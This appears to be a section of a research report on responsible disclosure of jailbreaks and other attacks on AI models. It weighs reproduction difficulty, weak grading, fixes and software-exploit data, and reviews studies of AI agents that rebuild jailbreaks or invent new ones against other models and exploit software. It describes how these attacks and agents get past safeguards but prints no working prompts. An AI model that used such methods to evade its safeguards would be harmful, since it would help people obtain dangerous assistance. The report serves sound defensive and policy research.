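The observation of engineers is weak evidence as reported. The paper does not state that they failed, and "engineers" implies only that there were at least two. If exactly two tried and both failed, the result would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Reporting the number of engineers, their hours and how far they got would have posed little security risk and would have let readers judge the barrier. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that researchers who withhold operational details keep configurations, outputs and scoring records for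 authorised auditors or trusted reviewers. The logs of a reproduction test could be kept with these records.

It is also unclear how closely the engineers resembled determined attackers. They were probably more skilled than most criminals, which makes their difficulties reassuring. But an engineer who tries out a paper as one task among several may stop after a few days, while a well-funded group can assign several people for months. Such a group could easily do work that took one company researcher several weeks, even if working without help doubled or tripled the time. The institute notes that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries, who would struggle to implement the method. The reported evidence suggests that the difficulty of reproducing the attack is a barrier to those people, but it is much weaker evidence of a barrier to a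 capable state or criminal organisation.

Account bans are a separate obstacle, which the institute did not measure because its accounts were exempt from enforcement. It acknowledged that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier flagged a tenth of the 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after 100 flags. An attacker would then need 660 accounts, instead of the one needed on a service that never bans anyone, and the $330 would be a small part of the cost. Unlike the skill barrier, bans would remain an obstacle even if someone released working code. Because their effect depends entirely on how well each developer monitors its users, a finder should report them separately from the weeks of engineering.

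The engineers' difficulties also reflect only how hard the attack was to reproduce when they tried it. A finder who relies on a reproduction test to justify publishing should therefore repeat the test when a public implementation, a clearer explanation or better AI coding tools appear, especially before releasing further details.

### Why published attacks often fail to reproduce

Testers may fail to repeat an attack for reasons unrelated to their skill, commonly because the code is missing or broken. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. These included papers on defences and other security research as well as attacks. About 60% of the papers came without code. The researchers tried to run the code for the other 298,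 allowing up to an hour for setup and debugging and up to ten hours for training a model.

About 56% of those code packages did not run. Only 20% ran and gave results consistent with the paper, which is about 8% of all 744 papers. Most of the remainder ran but lacked necessary settings or usable output. One package, from a paper that claimed better performance, printed only "DONE!". Common problems included unspecified software versions, missing files, confusing instructions, unusual hardware and code that was never meant to reproduce the paper's results. Olszewski and colleagues advise researchers to check that a non-expert can run their code from the instructions alone. For a dangerous attack, the same check would show whether the package is safe to release.

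Many conferences now ask volunteers to check authors' code, but this cannot replace a test of the draft. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the checks are optional and that most venues run them after accepting the paper. The badges for functional and reusable code certify only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

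A company can update a commercial chatbot without changing its name, and once it retires a model, outsiders can no longer repeat an attack on it. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine methodological problems, and authors had discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. More than a fifth of the papers did not identify the exact model used. This matters for jailbreaks because, in the researchers' own experiments, resistance varied between versions of a model and with how far it had been compressed to save memory. They recommend recording the exact version or the date of access.

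Testers may also build something other than the original attack. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks in African languages, uses the name Boundary Point Jailbreaking for a procedure far simpler than the institute's. Results from the simpler procedure are poor evidence of how well the original works or how hard it is to reproduce.

Chance also affects whether a repeat test succeeds, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. A finder who made 90 attempts and a tester who made one could both report honestly and still seem to contradict each other.

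Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, 100 times without any jailbreak. A fairly strict automated grader found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. Anyone who measures an attack over many attempts should therefore send the plain requests equally often, or they may credit the attack with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

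### How weak grading makes attacks look stronger

The best-known failed replication concerns a jailbreak that relied on translation. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an answer that appeared to contain dangerous instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and read the full answers. The model had stopped refusing, but its answers were generally vacuous or incoherent, and the ones they printed contained no actionable information.

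Many researchers at the time counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests and an automated grader, to measure how useful the answers were. The grader decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

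"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A nonsensical answer that does not refuse gets 0 for both ratings, so it scores 0, the same as a refusal. A grader that only searches for refusal phrases would count that nonsensical answer as a complete success.

The researchers compared their grader, StrongREJECT, and seven others with the judgements of five paid raters on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the attacks' success by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT's main version overstated it by 0.01. When they tried 37 jailbreak methods on three models, most scored well below the figures in the papers that had introduced them. The models were still vulnerable, because an attacker who had all 37 methods and used the best one for each request would score 0.95 or more on average against each model.

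The grading problem has persisted. In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation jailbreak on three small models, with 50 requests for each. Searching for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a newer language model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions gave 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked the stricter grader against human judgements, and they caution that disagreement between graders does not by itself show which is wrong. But on one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review only translated the request back into English, which clearly does not help an attacker.

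### Deciding what a failed reproduction means

A finder or reviewer who accepts an inflated success rate may treat an attack that barely works as a serious danger. The developer then spends time on it that should have gone to a more serious report, and other researchers wait months for a paper that could have been published at once. The best safeguard is for someone outside the team to read a sample of complete answers before anyone negotiates an embargo. For technical subjects, that person needs to know enough to recognise answers that sound confident but are nonsense.

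An attack that was judged harmless can also become harmful as models improve. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, which helps to explain the empty answers. Zhu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks in more capable models. Across 28 jailbreaks and five scientific tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Some jailbreaks disguised requests so heavily that Haiku could not understand them, although the more capable Opus 4.5 could. An attack that produced gibberish in 2024 may therefore produce useful answers from a current model, if it still gets past the safeguards. Before releasing the full details of an attack that seems to have failed, the finder should try it on the strongest models available.

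The opposite mistake is to treat poor documentation as a lasting skill barrier. If testers give up because the draft omits a software version, the attack looks difficult, but one patient reader can find the right version and post it for everyone else. Olszewski and colleagues allowed an hour for each code package, which was reasonable for a survey of 298, but a motivated attacker would keep trying. Their survey cites an earlier study by Raff, who replicated 62% of 255 machine-learning papers from the described methods. The 62% and the 20% are not directly comparable because the papers and tests differed, but Raff's result shows how much a reader can sometimes do without the original code.

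A more recent study of jailbreaks found similar results. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, eight of them from the paper's text alone. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published rates, but overshoots and undershoots partly cancelled out, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. Only two attacks fell more than ten points short. The study included only papers that reported results on two standard sets of requests, so attacks on heavily defended commercial systems may be harder to rebuild. For this comparison, Fang and colleagues also used each original paper's definition of success. Matching a published rate therefore shows that someone can rebuild the attack, but if the original grading was weak, it does not show that the answers are useful.

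The finder can use a reproduction test to distinguish poor documentation from real difficulty by following up on failures. When testers get stuck on a missing file or an unstated setting, the finder can supply it, record the help and let them continue. If they then finish within a day, the draft was only badly written, and the finder should assume that the public will soon overcome the same obstacle. If they have every routine detail and still cannot make the attack work after several weeks, while the finder can demonstrate it on the same system, the obstacle is much more likely to be a lack of skill.

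## Comparing the attack with software exploits

Most knowledge about the effects of publishing attacks comes from software. Security researchers have argued for decades about when to release an exploit (code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw), and they have data on what attackers did afterwards. Someone who finds an AI attack can use some of this experience, but other parts would lead to the wrong decision, mainly because AI developers cannot fix flaws the way software vendors do.

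### Factor by factor

The table compares a typical software exploit with attacks on hosted AI models, which run on the developer's servers, and on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Each entry is a generalisation with exceptions. The patching times come from Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, which covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and draws on scans of computers at nearly 500 organisations.

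| Factor | Software exploit | Attack on a hosted model | Attack on a model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill to reuse | None for a packaged tool; expert work for a bare description | None for a prompt that still works; weeks of expert work for some algorithms | Often little, because users can remove the safeguards themselves |
| Reliability | Usually high on a matching version | Varies between attempts, even with the same prompt | Varies, but attackers can retry without limit |
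| Dependence on version | High, but old versions stay in use for years | High, and the developer can change the model without notice | A saved copy never changes, so a working attack keeps working |
| Transfer to other targets | Mostly to products that share the code | Sometimes to other companies' models, especially after rewording | Often to models built from the same weights, sometimes to hosted ones |
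| Whether a fix exists | Usually, and it removes the bug | Often a partial one that blocks a technique | Only in a new release |
| How fast a fix spreads | Half of vulnerable installations in about 22 days (Google, Microsoft) or about 900 days (Linux, SAP) | To all users at once | Only to people who choose to replace their copy |
| Whether the fix reveals the flaw | Often, because attackers can compare old and new code | Rarely, because the safeguards stay on the developer's servers | Rarely, because changes in weights are hard to interpret |
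| Whether the vendor can watch attempts | Rarely, if the product runs on customers' machines | Yes, because every request passes through its servers | No |

A software exploit normally depends on an error in particular code, so it fails against competitors' products without that code. Jailbreaks often exploit tendencies that many models share. For example, attacks that FAR.AI rebuilt from published ideas worked on models from two companies. Someone who finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer of the model she tested may therefore leave other developers exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the secrecy terms of some reporting programmes do not clearly allow her to warn the others.

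When a model is customised, a working proof of concept is only weak evidence that other people are at risk. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner, so an image that fools one phone might have no effect on another.

Software exploits and jailbreaks also harm different people. A software exploit usually harms the person or company running the product, who can install a patch or switch the product off after reading about the flaw. With a jailbreak, the person using the product is the attacker, and the potential victims are members of the public who may never have used the chatbot and have nothing to patch. One of the oldest arguments for publishing software flaws is that users can then protect themselves. This argument gives little support to publishing a jailbreak, but it still applies to prompt injection, where users can stop an agent from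 reading their email until the developer improves it. The better arguments for publishing a jailbreak are that it puts pressure on the developer and lets other developers test their own models.

### How fixes differ

A software patch removes the bug but reaches users slowly. Kenna Security found that, for several vendors, organisations took years to go from fixing half of their vulnerable installations to fixing three-quarters. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to work out what changed and then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details.

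A developer can change a hosted model for every user in a day, without giving attackers new code to inspect, so the main reason for Project Zero's extra 30 days does not apply. But the change often blocks only the specific technique. When Anthropic's researchers ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the company's classifiers after the notice period had ended, most attempts still got through. A software exploit published after the patch fails on every updated machine, but a jailbreak published after a narrow fix still gives readers a good starting point for the next one.

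Developers and researchers disagree about how narrow such fixes have to be. Google has argued that jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix, and it does not handle them through its disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Once the developer reports a fix, the finder can check which description fits her case by trying a dozen reworded versions of the attack, with permission. If they all fail, the fix is more like a software patch, and publication is safer. If several work, she should treat the flaw as open, even if the developer calls it fixed.

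Some fixes also make the product worse. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers in which the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool it more than half the time. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set out when such a trade is worthwhile. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it resistant, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. If every error costs the same and the resistant model defeats every attack, apart from its ordinary errors, the two models cost the same when

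*z* = *A* × *p*

A model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of its inputs can thus give up as much as 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to defeat them. The competition winner lost 17 points from a starting accuracy of 79%, so attacks would have to make up about 22% of its inputs to justify that loss. The true threshold is higher, because the model did not defeat every attack. But a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error. If it does 100 times as much, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.3%.

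A developer may therefore have good reasons to leave a reported flaw unfixed, so a finder should ask early whether to expect a fix. Lohn and Hoffman add that British government policy is not to disclose individual flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one brings no security benefit. They warn that applying this logic to machine learning could leave many users unaware of the risks they take.

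A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. It can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep the old one, so delaying publication of an attack does not give the developer time for a complete fix. A new jailbreak for an open-weight model also usually adds little, since an attacker with the weights can easily train away the refusals. A delay is still justified if companies that build products on the model need time to add their own filters, or if the attack also works on hosted models, which the finder should check before publishing.

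### What happens after a software flaw becomes public

The clearest evidence comparing attacks before and after disclosure concerns zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) summarises a study the pair published in 2012. They took malicious files that the antivirus company Symantec had linked to known flaws and searched download records from 11 million Windows computers to see when each file first appeared. A file that appeared before the flaw was disclosed indicated a zero-day attack.

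"Before We Knew It", a study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Nobody had previously connected 11 of them with zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of different malicious files used in the attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

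These results suggest that a secret exploit tends to stay with a few attackers and that disclosure spreads it to many more. But part of the rise may come from the original attackers, who have less reason to use the exploit sparingly once a patch is on the way. The method also found only files that Symantec eventually recognised, so it may have missed stealthy early attacks. It missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year, including some that attackers used through websites. Counting files also exaggerates the growth if criminals repackage the same exploit many times, although Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain most of the growth.

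*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) checked 75,807 software flaws against two common public collections of exploits over six years. Only 4.1% of the flaws had public exploit code within a year. When code did appear, the median time was two days. The mean was 91 days because a few exploits arrived very late.

Later counts are higher, including those in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) and the security company Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). The 2023 paper describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public forecast of which flaws attackers will exploit.

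| Source | Flaws counted | Share with public exploit code | Share with recorded exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | 75,807 over six years | 4.1% within a year | Not measured |
| Kenna Security | 59,695 from 2017 to 2020 | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* | 192,035 published by the end of 2022 | 12.6% | 6.4% |
| Flashpoint | 21,667 from the first half of 2026 | 19% | No comparable figure |

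The rising percentages do not show a steady trend, because each count used different collections and allowed a different amount of time for exploit code to appear. The quality of the code also varies. VulnCheck (2026), another security company, tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws registered in 2025 and linked much of the year's growth to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which did not work. As with attacks on AI, publishing an exploit does not always make it usable by everyone.

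EPSS gives each flaw a probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. Version 3 uses 1,477 inputs, three of which record whether exploit code is available in Exploit-DB, on GitHub or in Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit. The model combines 65 decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so how much public exploit code raises a flaw's score depends on the product and the flaw's type and age. At its best-balanced setting, the model flagged 3.5% of all flaws. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of the flagged flaws within the month, and the flagged group included 67.8% of all the flaws they tried. Empirical Security announced a fifth version for June 2026 in *EPSS V5 Is Here* and describes it as a 23% improvement.

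EPSS forecasts exploitation, and its forecasts can be based on any factors that tend to accompany attacks, whether or not they cause them. An EPSS score therefore doesn't measure the effect of publishing an exploit.

### Separating the effect of publication from correlation

The correlation is strong in Kenna Security's data, where attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code but only 2.6% of those without it. About 1.3% of all flaws had both public code and recorded exploitation. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it and affected six times as many organisations. Among exploited flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, those with public code had nearly 30 times as much activity.

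Publication probably explains part of this, since criminals can copy public code into their own tools. But popular products attract both researchers, who write exploits, and criminals, who want many victims. Attacks can also come first and prompt researchers to write and publish code. Kenna Security also found that the relationship was fairly loose across vendors. Attackers exploited Adobe's flaws far more often than expected from the amount of public code, and Apple's less often. Attackers don't always need public code either, since about a third of the 2025 flaws that VulnCheck linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

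Kenna Security also compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose code came out afterwards. Exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier when the code came first. Organisations took an average of 63 days to patch these flaws, compared with 53 for the others, so early code did not appear to push them to act sooner. The detection rules that security products rely on also appeared later, which suggests that early code had not merely helped defenders notice attacks.

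These are useful tests, but the company's claim to have ruled out all other explanations goes too far. It measured the 98 days from the release of the patch, so a slow patch alone can make attacks look early. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws exactly 100 days after each becomes public. One vendor releases its patch on day 10 and the other on day 60. The attacks come 90 days after the first patch and 40 days after the second, although the attackers moved at the same speed. Exploit code is more likely to come out before a slow patch than before a fast one, so some of the 98 days may reflect slow vendors.

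A fairer comparison would match flaws of the same type in the same product and record whether exploit code appeared before the first attack. Until someone does this on a large scale, the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Releasing working code before a fix very probably helps attackers, but there is too little evidence to assume that it will multiply attacks by 15, and even less to apply that figure to a jailbreak.

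Recent figures on how quickly software flaws are exploited seem to disagree. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident investigation business, put the mean time to exploit at about minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average about a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck analysis of 495 flaws with newly recorded exploitation, found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Exploitation had begun by the day of publication for 23.4% of the flaws, compared with 28.9% the year before.

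Both sets of figures can be right. Mandiant counts from the patch and uses a mean, which a few long zero-day campaigns can pull down sharply. Garrity counts from publication, uses a median and includes old flaws that attackers had only recently begun to exploit. Both sets show that many attackers do not wait for publication, and secrecy provides no protection against those attackers.

Publication could still affect how far an attack spreads, which the date of its first use does not measure. According to the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one organisation in ten. A finder who learns that somebody has already used an attack should ask how many people have it. If only a few do, publishing working code could still do much more harm.

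### Evidence of attacks on AI systems in real use

For years, the best evidence suggested that criminals ignored most academic attacks on AI. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found only two reports under "evasion" and six under "adversarial machine learning". The title refers to the standard academic method, which calculates how each small change to an input would alter a model's output.

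The researchers then examined a commercial system that detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the system. Of those 100, 25 showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 had cropped images. These simple changes required no calculations, and phishers had used similar tricks for decades.

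The sample contained only pages the detector had classified with low confidence, so the analysts would never have seen an attack that made the detector classify a fake page as legitimate with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker designed it. The study is good evidence that simple tricks were common and often sufficient, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks were absent.

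The same researchers analysed a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, which used the fewest queries, consisted of two people with extensive knowledge of web pages. They finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, though this overstates their work because they had waited to see how others were doing. A person working alone came third, finishing after 12 days. The fourth team probably automated its attempts and needed little human effort. A finder who reported only the number of queries would therefore have made the most skilled attack look like the one that took the least effort.

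Academic attacks may also assume access that real attackers lack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a published method for hospital staff to hide improper access to patients' records from a detection model. The attacker needed full access to the model, which doctors and nurses would not normally have, and did best with a complete record of who had opened which files. With only 30% of the record, the attack's success rate for cover-up requests fell from 100% to 25%. Even 30% was unrealistic, since that share of a week's record came to about 25,000 requests and a typical doctor would see about 140 patients. An insider with enough access to carry out the attack could probably bypass the detector.

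In 2022, the easiest way past a phishing detector was to blur a logo, so a published algorithm was irrelevant to most criminals. With chatbots, pasting a published prompt may be the easiest way past the safeguards. Apruzzese and colleagues found that attackers prefer whatever is easy. If that is still true, it is a reason to worry about jailbreaks that anyone can copy, and to worry less about those that take weeks to rebuild. Criminals can find plenty of jailbreaks on social media, but how often they copy them is harder to establish.

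The most alarming reports are second-hand. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking. If accurate, these reports are evidence that dangerous groups consider jailbreaks worth learning. They do not establish whether the groups copied published prompts or wrote their own, or whether the answers helped them do anything they could not have done before, so a finder cannot use them to estimate harm.

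Mandiant's evidence comes first-hand from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Its investigators found a password-stealing program that looked for AI tools on infected computers and gave them prewritten prompts to search for useful files. Google's researchers also saw malicious software that queried language models during an attack, as well as "distillation attacks", which copy a commercial model's abilities by collecting its answers. But Kutscher concludes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This is strong evidence about break-ins at companies, but we can learn little from it about someone who asks a jailbroken chatbot for weapons advice at home, because nobody would call an incident team.

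VulnCheck has also recorded attacks directly, using decoy computers that run real vulnerable software. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, and the decoys recorded attacks on ten of them. Attackers broke into one product, LangFlow, stole login details that were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and installed cryptocurrency miners. The flaws were conventional software flaws in tools built around AI models, so the attackers did not have to fool a model. An attacker with stolen login details also does not have to worry about having an account banned.

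Developers of hosted models have the best evidence of whether an attack has already been used, because they can search their own records. A finder who reports an attack privately can ask the developer whether anyone used the technique before the report, and roughly how many accounts were involved. Software vendors often cannot answer these questions about products running on their customers' machines. A search that finds no earlier use is useful but not conclusive, since a developer that failed to block an attack may also fail to recognise it in its records.

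### When to follow software practice

Software disclosure practice fits prompt injection best, especially when the target is an agent that people install on their own computers. The users are the likely victims, they receive updates at different times, and they can protect themselves by switching off a feature. A finder can reasonably follow the usual sequence of reporting the attack privately, waiting for a fix, giving users time to update and then publishing in full, after checking before publication that the fix also stops reworded versions of the attack.

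It still makes sense to report a universal jailbreak of a hosted model privately to the developer. After the developer announces a fix, the finder should check whether variants still work and whether other companies' models are vulnerable before publishing everything. Users of a hosted model have no update to install, so the time is better spent testing the fix and warning the other developers than waiting for users.

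Software statistics are least useful for estimating the chance that someone will misuse a particular jailbreak. Kenna Security could calculate that attackers exploited 3.7% of flaws because the software industry keeps a public register of flaws and runs thousands of sensors that detect attacks. Jailbreaks have no comparable register, and AI developers hold most of the relevant records. The 3.7% also covers many minor flaws in obscure products. A universal jailbreak of a leading chatbot affects a product with a very large number of users and may require no skill to copy, so the chance that someone will misuse it is probably far higher than 3.7%.

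## Allowing for AI agents that do the skilled work

If human testers need weeks to reproduce an attack, that difficulty protects the public only while other people need the same skill to do it. A capable AI agent can now supply much of that skill by reading the paper, working out settings it leaves out, writing and running the code, and fixing the errors. The person directing the agent still needs money for computing and enough knowledge to recognise a working attack. The skill needed to reproduce an attack can therefore fall after publication, even if nobody releases more details.

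The expertise needed to reproduce an attack can also fall quickly. The AI Security Institute reports that the best models of 2023 could do hacking tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 models began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the complexity of an attack no longer shows how skilled the attacker is. It cites an Anthropic investigation of a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used a coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Later that year, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had left 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign to AI. The criminal's case is better evidence about skill, since a state group could presumably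 have hired experts.

### Agents that rebuild or invent attacks on AI

The first careful test, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025), gave a reassuring result. It tested whether agents could break 75 published defences against adversarial examples. Of these, 51 were research code as originally released, and 24 had been rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. A defence counted as broken if the agent's altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research defences. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences.

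The obstacle was the untidy code rather than money, since an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Even the best agent got only 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 that relied on an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have. Carlini and colleagues also gave the agents earlier papers that explained how to break some of the defences, but this did not significantly raise the success rate, which suggests that published attacks were of little help to these agents in early 2025.

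That changed within about a year. In the conference version of the study, a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences. In the jailbreak study by Fang and colleagues, agents came close to the published success rates of 30 attacks, and a rebuild took 28 minutes on average. The agents ran on ordinary commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The 28 minutes excludes the work of designing the system, but its code is public, so other users can skip that work.

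Fang and colleagues also measured how much the original code helped by having the agents reproduce five attacks, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The gain ranged from about 5 points for simple attacks to 48.6 points for one with a lot of supporting machinery. The average gain probably overstates what code adds, because the five included the attacks on which the agents had most exceeded the published figures. Withholding the code still left readers with attacks that worked about two times in three. A finder who relies on withholding code should check whether her attack is one of the complicated ones.

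Agents can also devise attacks of their own. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in conversation, with no further human help. The reported success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests and Qwen3 on about 13%, partly because Qwen3 kept revealing its plan to the target. The attackers mostly used strategies that the researchers had listed in the instructions, so the attacks did require some human expertise at the start, but anyone can copy those instructions.

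The strongest results on attack algorithms come from *Claudini* (2026), in which agents repeatedly modified and tested more than 30 published methods. Against OpenAI's open-weight safeguard classifier, the agents' best method succeeded on 80% of unseen requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning published ideas. Agents that started with only one published method did far worse, even with internet access.

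This seems to suggest that agents depend heavily on public code, whereas Fang and colleagues found that agents could often manage without it. The instructions may explain the difference. In *Claudini*, the agents with one method were not told to look for others, and an attacker could simply ask an agent to rebuild the published methods first. *Claudini* released all the new attacks on the grounds that they were not a major advance and work only for someone who holds the target's weights. The second reason is stronger, because the need for weights keeps the attacks from working directly on hosted models.

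Evidence on current hosted models is less consistent. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, found that simple published attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that the researchers adapted by hand reached only 5.6%. Five months later, *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reported that an automated research agent succeeded 47.0% of the time on average against two commercial coding agents, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier search method. The two studies used different targets and mostly different tasks, so the gap between their results does not show how much attacks improved in those five months. But the research agent needed fewer queries than any earlier method, about 600 for each coding agent, which gives a developer fewer chances to notice the search.

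None of these studies asked agents to reproduce an attack as demanding as Boundary Point Jailbreaking against a well-defended commercial system, so they don't show whether it would still take the several weeks that a company researcher needed. But that figure dates from before February 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### What agents can do with software exploits

Reproducing a known software flaw resembles reproducing a published attack, because the agent starts from a problem someone else found. In May 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced ExploitBench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes five levels of progress, the highest of which is running any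 command on the target. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, reached that level on 21 of 41 flaws, according to gentic.news. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by September.

In December the AI Security Institute published results on a much larger task, breaking into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that, unlike an earlier test network, this one had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

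| Model | Test | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | ExploitBench | Average of 5.5 points out of 16 | $3,075 for 123 attempts, or $25 each |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ExploitBench | Average of 9.9 points out of 16 | $36,428 for 122 attempts, or about $299 each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | Median of $429 and 42.6 hours |
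| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs | Median of $168 and 15.4 hours |

Including failed attempts, the cost was about $1,735 for each of the 21 flaws that Mythos fully exploited. That is a small sum for a criminal group, and less than many specialists would charge for a few days' work.

If the 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra were independent, the true success rate under the same conditions could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Those conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the simulation had no security team watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what the model is capable of, but gives little evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version.

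AI agents still have limits even when safeguards don't block them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category.

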